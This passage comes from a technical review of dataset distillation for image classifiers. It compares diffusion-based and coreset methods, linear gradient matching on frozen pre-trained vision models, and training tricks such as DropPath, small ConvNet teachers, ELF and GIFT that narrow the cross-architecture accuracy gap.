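| AUM coreset | 10 | +2.3 | +1.6 | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| Random photographs | 50 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 62.6 |
| ManifoldGD | 50 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| VLCP | 50 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
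| FADRM+ | 50 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −3.1 | −4.6 |
| AUM coreset | 50 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

At 10 images per class, the transformers score far lower than the ResNets, but this also happens with photographs. Relative to photographs, the diffusion methods ManifoldGD and VLCP don't do consistently worse on the transformers than on the ResNets, so they don't show a real cross-architecture gap. FADRM+ shows the pattern such a gap should produce, with images that are slightly better than photographs for the ResNets but four points worse for the transformers.

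The soft labels probably shrink all these differences. FADRM+'s images are also less varied than the others on datasets with many classes, so transformers may benefit more from variety than from images free of a classifier's influence. Repeating the test with hard labels would be more informative.

### The price of realism

Realistic images reduce accuracy most when both the images and the dataset are small, as in the comparison of DEO with trajectory matching on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet with hard labels, Dey and colleagues report 20.1% for trajectory matching at 10 images per class, nearly three times the 6.9% for random photographs. At 50 images per class, the scores are 28.2% and 18.6%. Both tests use the same ConvNet that was used to create the distilled images, which is the most favorable case for pixel optimization.

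There is less evidence at one image per class. For ImageNet-1K with soft labels, *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* lists 6.1% for ManifoldGD, 5.9% for FADRM+ and 5.3% for random photographs. But each of these sets was drawn at random from one made for 50 images per class, so the results don't show how well a method does when it is run to produce a single image per class. On ImageNette, CaO$_2$ reaches 31.8% with hard labels. This is close to the best result from optimizing latent codes, the 34.4% that Moser and colleagues got with LD3M after discarding the harder real images. The comparison is rough because their figure is an average over four unfamiliar architectures and the image sizes differ.

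For ImageNet photographs at 10 or more images per class, there is little sign that using diffusion models lowers accuracy. When both use hard labels, the pixel-based methods that scale to this resolution perform as well as diffusion or worse.

### Distillation or sample selection?

A critic could say that these methods don't really distill anything, because a careful selection of photographs would also provide natural-looking pictures that are typical of a class and reasonably varied. If the objection is right, good coresets should do as well as the generated images.

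The AUM coreset method trains a ResNet18 on the full dataset for 60 epochs. After each epoch, it records each image's margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The average margin over all epochs measures how easy the image is. The method discards a share of the hardest images, then samples evenly across the remaining range of difficulty.

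In both ImageNet-1K comparisons above, this coreset beats every diffusion set shown. It takes six hours to build at any size, while ManifoldGD takes 12.8 hours at 10 images per class and 51.7 hours at 50, not counting the time to train the generator. Papers on distillation often compare against weaker coresets. On ImageWoof at 10 images per class, Li and colleagues list 32.0% for herding, 22.1% for K-Center (which picks images that are far apart) and 29.4% for random photographs.

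ManifoldGD does beat the best coreset on ImageNette at 10 images per class with hard labels, by 60.0% to 57.8% on a ResNet18, but at 50 a clustering-based coreset leads by 81.7% to 77.2%. The AUM coreset also had a tuning advantage, because *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* chose the share of hard images to discard by a ResNet18's hard-label accuracy on the same datasets. At 10 images per class on ImageNet-1K, that accuracy ranged from 10.1% when the method discarded a tenth of the images to 18.4% when it discarded nine tenths. Discarding half gave 15.1%, just below ManifoldGD. At 50 images per class, every setting beat ManifoldGD, so tuning can't explain AUM's lead there.

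DAP wasn't part of that benchmark. In Su and colleagues' tests on ImageNette, with a ResNet18 and hard labels, it beats random photographs by 10.6 points at 10 images per class and 7.0 points at 50. In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification*, the clustering coreset beats random photographs by 12.9 and 8.1 points. The training settings differ, but these results don't suggest that DAP's images contain more useful information than well-chosen photographs.

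An experiment by Su and colleagues themselves also fits the objection. They kept only 10 of the 100 images per class and retrained. On ImageWoof with a ResNet18, DAP fell from 43.9% for a set made at that size to 39.4%, while MGD$^3$ fell from 38.5% to 29.8%. Su and colleagues present DAP's smaller drop as a strength, and for a user it is one. But a small drop is also to be expected when images are sampled one at a time, with no attempt to make them work as a group.

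Diffusion sets may have a small cross-architecture gap for the same reason photographs do, and not because they solve the problem that pixel-optimized images have. Photographs favor no architecture by much, and even the AUM coreset, which relies on a ResNet18's scores, helps transformers as much as ResNets.

### The generator's own training data

GLaD worked about as well with an untrained generator as with a trained one because the matching loss supplied the information about the classes. A sampling method gets most of that information from the generator, so the generator's training matters much more.

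Su and colleagues ran DAP with both of their generators on ImageNet-1K at 10 images per class. DiT, which had trained on ImageNet, gave 49.1%, and Stable Diffusion gave 40.7%. They describe DAP as robust to the change of domain, but 8 points is a considerable loss, though the two models also differ in architecture. Raising the number of real images used for guidance from 500 to 1,500 added 8.6 points with Stable Diffusion and 4.5 with DiT, so guidance seems to supply part of what Stable Diffusion had not learned. (The paper labels these as hard-label scores, but the 49.1% is identical to its soft-label result and far above 18.9%, the highest hard-label score listed above for ImageNet-1K at this size.)

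Images sampled from DiT come from a large model already trained on all of ImageNet. Someone with a different kind of dataset would first have to train or fine-tune a generator on it, which may take more computation than the small training set saves. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* tests only ImageNet and its subsets, partly because several of the methods need a generator trained on the full dataset. It is therefore largely unknown how well diffusion sampling works on images unlike those in ImageNet.

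## Distilling against several networks or pre-trained ones

Sampling from a diffusion model reduces the distillation network's influence by dropping the matching loss. Another approach keeps the loss but computes it with several networks or with a large model pre-trained on other data.

### A pool of similar networks

Zhou, Zhong and Chen (2024), in *Improve Cross-Architecture Generalization on Dataset Distillation*, added a "model pool" to gradient matching. Each time gradient matching restarts with new random weights, it also picks a network design from the pool. It picks the standard three-block ConvNet with probability 0.9, and otherwise a variant with the same width and depth but a randomly chosen activation function, normalization layer and pooling method.

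The table gives accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 at 10 images per class. The MLP is a network with only fully connected layers.

| Networks used in distillation | MLP | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet only | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 30.0 | 15.6 |
| ConvNet (90%) and close variants | 29.2 | 24.7 | 22.5 | 30.2 | 15.7 |
| The same pool, second set of results | 30.5 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 35.0 | 18.7 |
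| ConvNet (90%), LeNet, AlexNet and VGG11 | 27.7 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 13.4 |
| The same four networks, 25% each | 25.9 | 17.9 | 13.7 | 24.6 | 11.0 |

In the main comparison, the pool of close variants raised average accuracy by about one point but did not improve the ResNet18's accuracy. The paper also lists a second set of results for what appears to be the same setting, and these are three points higher on average. That discrepancy is larger than the gain from the pool, and the paper gives no standard deviations, so it is hard to say how much the pool helps. Zhou, Zhong and Chen also don't report the ConvNet's accuracy when trained on the images distilled with the pool, so the gap between it and the other networks may not have narrowed.

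The last two rows show that adding LeNet, AlexNet and VGG11 to the pool in equal shares lowered accuracy on those three networks to well below what images made with the ConvNet alone achieve. With one image per class, the equal mixture gave 10% to 14% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Zhou, Zhong and Chen suggest that very different architectures need very different images, so the optimization does not converge. They therefore let one network dominate and keep the others similar to it, which limits how much variety the pool can add.

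Images that suit all four networks may still exist despite this failure. When Nguyen, Novak and colleagues alternated between three convolutional kernels, their images did well under all three. Kernel regression has no inner training run that could become unstable, so the failure may come from gradient matching or its settings.

### Matching gradients on a pre-trained model

Many practitioners now freeze a large pre-trained vision model and train only a linear classifier (a linear probe) on its features, instead of training a network from scratch. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann, 2025) introduces Linear Gradient Matching (LGM), a method designed for this use. The paper tests LGM with four models: CLIP, which learned from images and their captions; DINO-v2 and MoCo-v3, which learned from unlabeled images; and EVA-02,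 which combines several training approaches.

Let $\phi$ be the frozen model, which turns an image into a list of features. At each step, LGM draws a random linear classifier $W$ and passes a batch of real images and the synthetic images through $\phi$ and $W$. It then computes the classification losses $\ell_{\text{real}}$ and $\ell_{\text{syn}}$ and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos\!\left(\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{real}}}{\partial W},\; \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{syn}}}{\partial W}\right).$$

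This is gradient matching restricted to the last layer. The algorithm passes the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ back through $\phi$ to the synthetic images, but $\phi$ never changes. To test the images, the researchers train a new linear probe on them, using the same frozen model or a different one.

Xia, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching*, worked out what this loss compares. If the random classifier has small weights, it gives each of the $C$ classes a probability close to $1/C$. For balanced classes, the gradient for class $c$ is then approximately

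$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_c} \approx \frac{C-1}{C^2}\,\big(\bar\phi_{\text{other}} - \bar\phi_c\big),$$

where $\bar\phi_c$ is the average feature of class $c$ and $\bar\phi_{\text{other}}$ is the average over all other classes. LGM therefore comes close to distribution matching with a trained feature extractor, except that it compares differences between class averages instead of the averages themselves.

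The formula no longer contains $W$. When Xia and colleagues replaced the random classifiers with one fixed classifier, or with the formula, average accuracy changed by less than a point for all four models. The classifier's starting weights hardly matter here, although they mattered a great deal in Wang and colleagues' first experiments. The distilled data still depends heavily on the frozen weights in $\phi$.

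### Pyramids, colors and augmentation

Cazenavette and colleagues found that gradient matching alone produced images that fit one model and did poorly on others, so they added three measures to prevent this.

The first is an image pyramid. LGM stores each synthetic image as a set of layers $P_r$ with resolutions from 1×1, 2×2 and 4×4 up to 256×256. It enlarges every layer to full size, adds them together and squeezes the result into the valid range of pixel values:

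$$X = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{256}(P_r)\Big).$$

Optimization starts with only the coarsest layer and adds a finer one every 200 iterations. The full pyramid can still produce any image, because its last layer has one value per pixel. But changing one number in a coarse layer affects a large region at once, so the optimizer finds broad shapes before fine texture. A generator such as the one in GLaD also favors smooth patterns, but a pyramid doesn't require another network.

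The second measure is color decorrelation. The optimizer works with three color channels that vary independently, and a fixed linear transformation converts them to red, green and blue. This is meant to keep a model's color biases out of the images.

The third is augmentation. At each step, LGM makes ten copies of every synthetic image, randomly flips and crops each copy, adds noise, and computes the gradient on all the copies together. An image then has to work as training data under many small changes, which rules out patterns that depend on exact pixel positions.

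### Transfer between four models

The next table gives linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with one image per class. Each class-average photograph is the real image whose features, as computed by the model in that column, are closest to the average for its class.

| Images made with | CLIP | DINO-v2 | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.9 | 80.8 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
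| DINO-v2 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| EVA-02 | 75.5 | 86.4 | 89.0 | 67.7 |
| MoCo-v3 | 65.6 | 86.6 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| Class-average photographs | 77.1 | 86.9 | 80.9 | 77.7 |
| Random photographs | 56.6 | 74.8 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
| Full dataset | 92.5 | 95.2 | 94.1 | 89.4 |

A DINO-v2 probe trained on one synthetic image per class reaches 91.5% accuracy, less than four points below one trained on the full dataset. The images made with DINO-v2 also transfer best. On CLIP they reach 77.0%, nearly matching the 77.1% from the best real images, and on EVA-02 and MoCo-v3 they beat the best real images. Transfer is worst from CLIP to MoCo-v3, where the distilled images give 61.6% accuracy and random photographs give 61.4%.

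All four models are vision transformers of the same size class (ViT-B), so the table mainly compares pre-training rather than architectures. This makes it closer to a test of transfer between starting weights in smaller networks. Even with similar architectures, accuracy drops by an average of 9.4 points when images distilled with one model are used on another.

The photographs in the table have an advantage because they were chosen with the evaluation model. Xia and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by choosing photographs with one model and testing them on the others. These photographs average 78.5% over the twelve pairs, slightly more than LGM's distilled images. LGM's images score higher on eight of the pairs but much lower between CLIP and MoCo-v3. Photographs chosen with CLIP score 74.7% on MoCo-v3, 13 points more than the images distilled with CLIP.

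Distillation's advantage on other models also shrinks quickly as the number of images grows. Xia and colleagues distilled images with DINO-v2 and tested them on EVA-02. A version of LGM with a single augmentation beat random photographs by 18 points with one image per class and by half a point with ten.

### What the ablations say about causes

Cazenavette and colleagues removed each of the three measures in turn. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four distillation models and includes, for comparison, the photographs chosen with one model.

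| Images (ImageNet-100, one per class) | Same model | Other three models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGM, complete | 87.2 | 77.8 | 9.4 |
| Without color decorrelation | 86.5 | 76.4 | 10.1 |
| Without the pyramid | 85.7 | 67.1 | 18.6 |
| Without augmentation | 68.6 | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| Class-average photographs | 80.6 | 78.5 | 2.1 |

Removing the pyramid lowers performance by 1.5 points on the model that made the images and by 10.7 points on the others. This is some of the clearest evidence that fine pixel patterns reduce transfer. The pyramid does more than improve the images in general, since their own model can use them almost as well without it. The result also supports the view that GLaD's untrained generators helped by making images smoother. But LGM trains only a linear layer on frozen transformers, and fine texture may matter less when a ConvNet trains from scratch.

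Augmentation has a larger effect, though it is harder to interpret. Without it, the images become blobs of color with hardly any structure, and accuracy falls by 18.6 points on the same model and 44.5 on the others. Part of the loss could come from the test, because the linear probes normally train on flipped, cropped and noisy versions of the images. Images that the optimizer never adapted to those changes would be at a disadvantage.

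Color decorrelation matters least. It improves transfer by 6 points for images made with CLIP but reduces it by nearly 2 points for images made with MoCo-v3.

A detail of the augmentation can also make two models look mismatched. Xia and colleagues used an early version of the LGM code that added noise with a mean of 0.5 instead of 0, which brightened the images. For images made with their own method and EVA-02, correcting this raised accuracy on MoCo-v3 from 70.5% to 76.6% and changed the other three scores by at most 1.2 points. The two models alone may therefore not explain a given score in a cross-model table.

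### Do similar representations predict transfer?

Two models can represent images similarly even if they learned differently. Cazenavette and colleagues measured this similarity with mutual nearest neighbors. For each image, they found its $k$ nearest neighbors among the other images in each model's features, then computed the fraction of neighbors the two models shared. They compared this similarity with how well images distilled from ImageNet-1K transferred between models. To test transfer, they gave each test image the label of its nearest synthetic image instead of training a probe.

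| Pair of models | Shared neighbors | Transfer, first to second | Transfer, second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and MoCo-v3 | 0.18 | 46.6 | 57.2 |
| CLIP and DINO-v2 | 0.21 | 69.5 | 77.2 |
| CLIP and EVA-02 | 0.26 | 72.3 | 66.1 |
| EVA-02 and MoCo-v3 | 0.30 | 70.2 | 76.8 |
| DINO-v2 and MoCo-v3 | 0.31 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
| DINO-v2 and EVA-02 | 0.39 | 95.5 | 86.1 |

The transfer columns are normalized accuracies. Over the twelve directions, they correlate with shared neighbors at about 0.83, though four models give only six distinct similarity values. MoCo-v3 is about equally similar to EVA-02 and DINO-v2, but images distilled with DINO-v2 transfer to it 21 points better than those distilled with EVA-02. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that the quality of the distillation model matters as well as similarity, since DINO-v2 is the most accurate of the four on the full dataset.

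Xia and colleagues attribute the poor transfer between CLIP and MoCo-v3 to inconsistencies between the two models. That can't be the whole explanation, because class-average photographs lose only two or three points when transferred in either direction, while distilled images lose about 20. The difference in representation seems to hurt transfer most when an optimizer has fitted the images closely to one of the two models.

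The position of the distilled images among real ones suggests why. Cazenavette and colleagues plotted the features of images from ten fruit classes and found the distilled images at the edge of their class or outside it, far from its average. LGM matches the differences between classes, so it can benefit from exaggerating what separates them. An image that exaggerates the distinctions one model makes may not exaggerate those of another, whereas a photograph that is typical for one model is probably fairly typical for both.

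Distilled images can also reflect the mistakes of the model used to distill them. In the Spawrious dataset, each of four dog breeds appears against its own kind of background, and the test set changes the pairing. A DINO-v2 probe trained on the full dataset reaches 78% on the test set, but a MoCo-v3 probe reaches only 36%. The images distilled with DINO-v2 show recognizable dogs, while those from MoCo-v3 show mostly the background. Another model trained on the MoCo-v3 images would have little chance of learning the breeds.

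### Later methods, with better and worse transfer

Xia and colleagues used their formula to simplify LGM. Their method, Statistical Flow Matching, computes the class averages over the whole dataset once and matches the differences between them, instead of estimating them from a new batch at every step. It keeps LGM's pyramid and augmentations. With ten augmentations, it averages 88.5% on the model used for distillation and 82.2% on other models, which narrows the difference to about six points and beats the class-average photographs by almost four. The photographs are still two to three points better for transfer between CLIP and MoCo-v3, in both directions. With one augmentation, the method still averages 79.7% on other models, and on EVA-02 it takes 18 minutes and 16 GB of memory, compared with about 80 minutes and 165 GB for LGM with ten.

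They also tested images made with the ViT-B version of DINO-v2 on two other sizes of the model. The larger ViT-L reached 90.4%, compared with 90.6% on the original, and the smaller ViT-S reached 84.9%. For frozen models, how a network learned seems to matter more than its size, since moving to a larger network with similar pre-training lowered the result by only 0.2 points, while moving to a network of the same size with different pre-training often lowered it by 10 points or more.

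A distilled dataset that works well on one model may not transfer to others at all. *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind KIP to a frozen model. Only a linear classifier is trained, so ridge regression on the model's features gives the classifier's final weights exactly, whatever its starting weights. The method, CLP-DD, replaces KIP's squared error on real images with a classification loss. On ImageNet-1K with DINO-v2, CLP-DD reached 75.6% accuracy, about the same as LGM's 75.0%, and each iteration was 14 times faster.

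On ImageNet-100, CLP-DD averages 85.0% on the model used for distillation but 51.8% on the other three. In all twelve cross-model tests, its distilled images score lower than random photographs do on the same evaluation model. Removing the classifier's initialization from the calculation evidently does not remove the dependence on the frozen features.

CLP-DD optimizes pixels directly, without a pyramid, and uses cropping and noise but not LGM's ten copies. Its images are highly textured, which fits the LGM ablations, though Peng and colleagues didn't try adding a pyramid to test this. When they replaced the classification loss with squared error, accuracy on DINO-v2, the model used for distillation, fell only from 89.2% to 88.3%, but average accuracy on the other models fell from 50.9% to 37.5%.

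Other researchers distill without class labels. *Boost Self-Supervised Dataset Distillation via Parameterization, Predefined Augmentation, and Approximation* (Yu, Yao and Chiu, 2025) argues that labels push the images toward features that separate the classes for one particular model. The paper builds on KRR-ST, a 2024 method that trains a teacher on unlabeled images. KRR-ST then optimizes pairs of a synthetic image and a list of target features, so that a new network trained on the pairs produces the teacher's features on real images. Like FRePo, KRR-ST solves for the last layer exactly and draws on a pool of networks at different stages of training.

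KRR-ST leaves out augmentation because random changes bias the gradients in its nested optimization. Yu and colleagues restore it by fixing the set of augmentations in advance and storing how each one shifts the target features. They also build all the images from a shared set of basic patterns, which saves storage. Their evaluation network trains from scratch and can have a different architecture, so it tests the cross-architecture gap more directly than swapping frozen transformers does. They report better transfer across architectures than earlier methods. However, the stored features come from a teacher, as soft labels do, so some of the transfer may come from the targets rather than the images.

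## Changing how the evaluation network is trained

Someone who receives a finished distilled dataset can't change the distillation network but can still choose how to train a different network on the images. Zhong and Liu's method includes the better training settings that helped their ResNet50. It also makes deep networks behave like shallower ones during training and has them imitate a small ConvNet.

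### Skipping layers

A ResNet's shortcuts carry each block's input $x$ past its layers, so the network still works without those layers. DropPath, an older regularization technique, leaves them out at random during training:

$$y = x + \frac{m}{p}\,F(x),$$

where $F(x)$ is the output of the block's layers, and $m$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the keep rate $p$ makes the average output the same as at test time, when every layer is active. With a keep rate of 0.5, each training step uses about half of the blocks, so the ResNet's effective depth is closer to that of the ConvNet that made the images.

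Zhong and Liu change the keep rate in three phases. It stays at 1 for the first 500 epochs, because random skipping makes it harder for an untrained network to learn anything. It then falls by 0.1 every 500 epochs until it reaches 0.5. For the last 1,000 of the 4,000 epochs it is 0.8, which helps training settle. Random skipping doesn't always help. A constant keep rate of 0.5 lowered the accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on FRePo images from 55.6% to 46.2%.

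AlexNet and VGG11 have no shortcuts, so skipping a layer would cut off the signal. For these networks, the method adds a temporary shortcut that is active only when training skips the layer.

### A small teacher

Knowledge distillation normally uses a large teacher and a small student. On distilled images, the small ConvNet is usually the more accurate network, so Zhong and Liu reverse the roles. They first train a three-block ConvNet on the distilled images, then train the larger network on the same images with the loss

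$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}(y_s, y_t) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(y_s, y).$$

Here $y_s$ and $y_t$ are the outputs of the student and the teacher, and $y$ is the label. The first term measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's, and the second is the ordinary classification loss. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the temperature $\tau$ is 1.5.

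The method also uses the Lion optimizer, resets the learning rate whenever the keep rate changes, and applies two random augmentations to each image instead of one. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) for networks trained on images distilled by trajectory matching, before and after all these changes. For the ConvNet, only the optimizer, learning-rate schedule and augmentation change.

| Evaluation network | 1 IPC | 10 IPC | 50 IPC |
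|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 48.3 → 46.8 | 63.6 → 65.0 | 70.2 → 70.5 |
| ResNet18 | 37.2 → 47.2 | 48.9 → 67.4 | 62.3 → 71.0 |
| AlexNet | 40.5 → 47.3 | 56.9 → 68.3 | 67.5 → 72.0 |
| VGG11 | 39.3 → 44.1 | 52.6 → 67.1 | 63.0 → 69.5 |
| ResNet50 | 22.4 → 43.0 | 28.1 → 63.8 | 53.1 → 70.0 |

At 10 images per class, three of the four larger networks overtake the ConvNet, and the ResNet50 comes within about a percentage point of it. At one image per class, all four remain below the ConvNet's original 48.3%. Results at that size also depend heavily on the number of augmentations per image. On FRePo images, the ResNet50 reaches 41.5% with four augmentations and 33.8% with two.

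The next table separates the components for trajectory matching at 10 images per class. Every column includes the improved optimizer, schedule and augmentation.

| Evaluation network | Neither | Teacher only | DropPath only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 51.3 | 61.4 | 60.7 | 67.4 |
| AlexNet | 60.7 | 52.7 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| VGG11 | 56.0 | 48.8 | 57.6 | 67.1 |
| ResNet50 | 39.8 | 49.9 | 47.5 | 63.8 |

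The teacher and DropPath work much better together than separately. For AlexNet, each lowers accuracy when used alone, but the combination raises it by almost 8 points. Zhong and Liu suggest that a student has trouble imitating a teacher with a very different architecture unless DropPath makes the two more alike. This explanation doesn't fit all the results in the table, because the teacher alone helps ResNet50, the deepest network, and hurts AlexNet and VGG11, which are more like the ConvNet.

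The ordinary training settings contribute about as much as DropPath and the teacher. A ResNet18 trained on FRePo images at 10 per class reached 55.6% accuracy in the original setup and 61.0% with only the improved settings. DropPath and the teacher gave 61.6% with a more standard optimizer, schedule and augmentation, and 66.6% with the improved settings.

### Results without the teacher

The obvious objection to this method is that the teacher uses the original architecture. If a ResNet18 learns well only while copying a ConvNet, the distilled images haven't been shown to work for a ResNet18 on their own. The DropPath-only results avoid this problem because the student learns only from the images and their labels. The table shows how many points each network trails the ConvNet at 10 images per class, with a negative number meaning it is ahead. The last two columns for each method compare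 the network with a ConvNet that also has the improved settings.

| Evaluation network | Trajectory matching, original | No teacher | Full method | FRePo, original | No teacher | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 14.7 | 4.3 | −2.4 | 7.4 | 0.8 | −1.9 |
| AlexNet | 6.7 | 5.8 | −3.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| VGG11 | 11.0 | 7.4 | −2.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | −0.7 |
| ResNet50 | 35.5 | 17.5 | 1.2 | 18.6 | 10.7 | 2.3 |

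Without a teacher, the ResNet18 closes most of its gap with the ConvNet on both kinds of images, and the ResNet50 closes about half. A good part of the published gap for ResNets therefore comes from training them badly, and the standard scores understate how useful the images are to them. On trajectory-matching images, every other network still scores at least 4 points below the ConvNet, while on FRePo images only the ResNet50 is still far behind.

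DropPath could help because it regularizes the network, which is useful on any small dataset, or because it makes a deep network more like the shallow one that produced the images. Zhong and Liu's experiments on real photographs support the first explanation. With ordinary training, both ResNets did worse than the ConvNet on fewer than about 1,000 random CIFAR-10 photographs, but with DropPath and a ConvNet teacher they beat it on as few as 100. Those photographs had not been optimized for a ConvNet, so there was no architecture mismatch to correct.

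The same experiment slightly weakens the objection to the teacher, because a small teacher helped even though its architecture had no special connection to the data. The benefit faded or reversed above about 2,500 photographs, where the ConvNet was too inaccurate to be a good teacher. At those sizes, a ResNet18 teacher helped the ResNet50. It is hard to say how much of the improvement on distilled images is also independent of such a connection. Accuracy on 100 photographs is so low that gains in percentage points aren't comparable with those on distilled images, and the photograph experiment used DropPath and the teacher together.

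The teacher also learns only from the distilled images, so it adds no information from the real dataset. A user needs only the images and the ConvNet's design, and training a ConvNet on 100 images takes little compute. This may be good enough in practice, even though it doesn't show that the images suit a ResNet.

A small teacher alone isn't a reliable remedy. Zhou, Zhong and Chen used the same loss with a ConvNet teacher on gradient-matching images, but without DropPath. At 10 images per class, the teacher raised accuracy from 15.6% to 19.4% on a ResNet18 and from 30.4% to 35.7% on a VGG11, but added at most 1.5 points on AlexNet, LeNet and a fully connected network. Combining the teacher with their model pool brought the ResNet18 to 21.5%, less than half the ConvNet's 44.6%.

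### Supplying the ConvNet's features

Zhao and colleagues (2023) give the evaluation network more detailed help. Their method, ELF (short for "evaluation with distillation feature"), uses a ConvNet already trained on the full real dataset. It passes each distilled image $\tilde{x}$ through this ConvNet and takes the features from the last convolutional block, $h(\tilde{x})$. It also splits the evaluation network into a front part, $M_{\text{front}}$, and a rear part, $M_{\text{rear}}$, at a layer where the features have the same shape. The network then trains on the sum of three losses:

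$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\ell\big(M(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y}\big)}_{\text{task}} + \underbrace{D\big(h(\tilde{x}), M_{\text{front}}(\tilde{x})\big)}_{\text{front}} + \underbrace{\ell\big(M_{\text{rear}}(h(\tilde{x})), \tilde{y}\big)}_{\text{rear}}.$$

The first loss is the usual classification loss. The second trains the front part to reproduce the ConvNet's features, and the third trains the rear part to classify images from those features. At test time, the evaluation network runs without the ConvNet.

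The table shows the effect of ELF on images distilled by trajectory matching, with 10 images per class. For comparison, the ConvNet-IN used for distillation reaches 63.5% on CIFAR-10 and 39.6% on CIFAR-100 without ELF.

| Evaluation network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, ELF | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, ELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet-BN | 47.3 | 58.4 | 31.7 | 39.3 |
| ResNet18-IN | 44.7 | 55.1 | 26.4 | 38.5 |
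| ResNet18-BN | 42.3 | 50.2 | 27.2 | 38.8 |
| VGG11-IN | 49.0 | 61.2 | 27.5 | 38.2 |
| VGG11-BN | 47.0 | 55.5 | 31.7 | 38.8 |

These gains are large, and on CIFAR-100 they bring all five networks within 1.5 points of the ConvNet-IN. ELF helps less with other distillation methods. On CIFAR-10, it added only 1.4 points to a ResNet18-IN trained on images from distribution matching and 0.3 points to one trained on images from augmented gradient matching.

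Nearly all the benefit comes from copying features. For a ResNet18-IN on CIFAR-100, adding only the front loss raised accuracy from 26.4% to 37.4%, while adding only the rear loss raised it to 27.8%. The distance $D$ also matters. Cross-entropy gave 38.5%, cosine similarity 31.1% and squared error 27.0%, which is hardly better than not copying features at all.

ELF is more open to the objection about the original architecture than Zhong and Liu's method, because its ConvNet was trained on all 50,000 real images and its features can carry information that the distilled images lack. On CIFAR-10, a ConvNet-BN trained with ELF on distribution-matching images reached 55.2% accuracy, while the distillation network reached 49.5% with the same images.

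The feature-swap experiment described earlier gives a fairer measure, because it gave the ConvNet the same help as the ResNet18. The ConvNet gained about 5 points and the ResNet18 about 12, which halved the gap between them. By that measure, any network might gain roughly 5 points from a well-trained guide, and the ResNet18's other 7 or so came from supplying something that it in particular lacked.

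Large gains may not require real data. Zhong and Liu's method, whose teacher was trained only on distilled data, added 18.5 points to a ResNet18 on trajectory-matching images, compared with 10.4 for ELF. The comparison is rough because Zhong and Liu's training runs are four times as long and their preprocessing may differ.

ELF also needs extra storage. The last block of a ConvNet with 256 filters outputs a 4-by-4 grid for each filter, or 4,096 numbers per CIFAR image, which is more than the image's 3,072 pixel values. The alternative to storing these features is to distribute the trained ConvNet with the images.

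*DRUPI* (2024) stores such features in the dataset as "feature labels" attached to each image, and uses an extra fully connected layer to match their shape to a different architecture. One of its feature labels has 32,768 numbers, or 128 after averaging over positions. *Label-Augmented Dataset Distillation* (2024) stores extra labels for parts of each image and adds a classification loss for every part. In both cases, the score on a new architecture depends on the added information as well as the images.

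### A different loss for the same labels

Shang, Sun and Lin (2024), in *GIFT*, change only how the network uses labels that already come with the dataset. GIFT mixes each soft label with a small amount of the hard label, which can correct some of the teacher's mistakes. It then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{f(\tilde{x}) \cdot \tilde{y}}{\lVert f(\tilde{x}) \rVert\,\lVert \tilde{y} \rVert},$$

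where $f(\tilde{x})$ is the network's output and $\tilde{y}$ the mixed label. This cosine loss depends on the direction of the output but not its size, which Shang and colleagues expect to make training more stable when the teacher and student have different architectures.

GIFT was tested on Tiny ImageNet at 10 images per class, using images from four distillation methods that used a ConvNet as the distillation network. The ConvNet gained 2.4 points on average. The five other networks, which included a ResNet101 and a Swin Transformer, also gained 2.4 points on average, but two large gains account for much of that, and the median gain was 1.3. GIFT therefore improves accuracy without narrowing the typical gap between the ConvNet and the other networks.

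GIFT's effect across different optimizers is much larger. For a ConvNet trained on RDED's images for CIFAR-100, accuracy with the original loss was 47.5% with AdamW, 17.8% with Adam and 1.9% with plain gradient descent. With GIFT, all three optimizers reached 50.6% to 53.7%. The 1.9% is barely above guessing, so the other settings were probably unsuitable for plain gradient descent. Still, the images were the same throughout, so a bad combination of loss and optimizer can easily be mistaken for bad data.

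### Teachers and settings in recent evaluations

The standard test on ImageNet-1K now includes a teacher. When *Dataset Distillation via Drifting* uses one soft label per image, it gets the label from a ResNet18 trained on the full dataset, averaging the predictions over ten random crops. The student's loss puts 90% of the weight on this soft label and 10% on the hard label. This loss is nearly the same as Zhong and Liu's, but the teacher here is trained on the real data.

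Such a teacher can train a student even when the images contain nothing useful. *DD-Ranking* reports that networks trained on random noise with a teacher's soft labels did substantially better than guessing.

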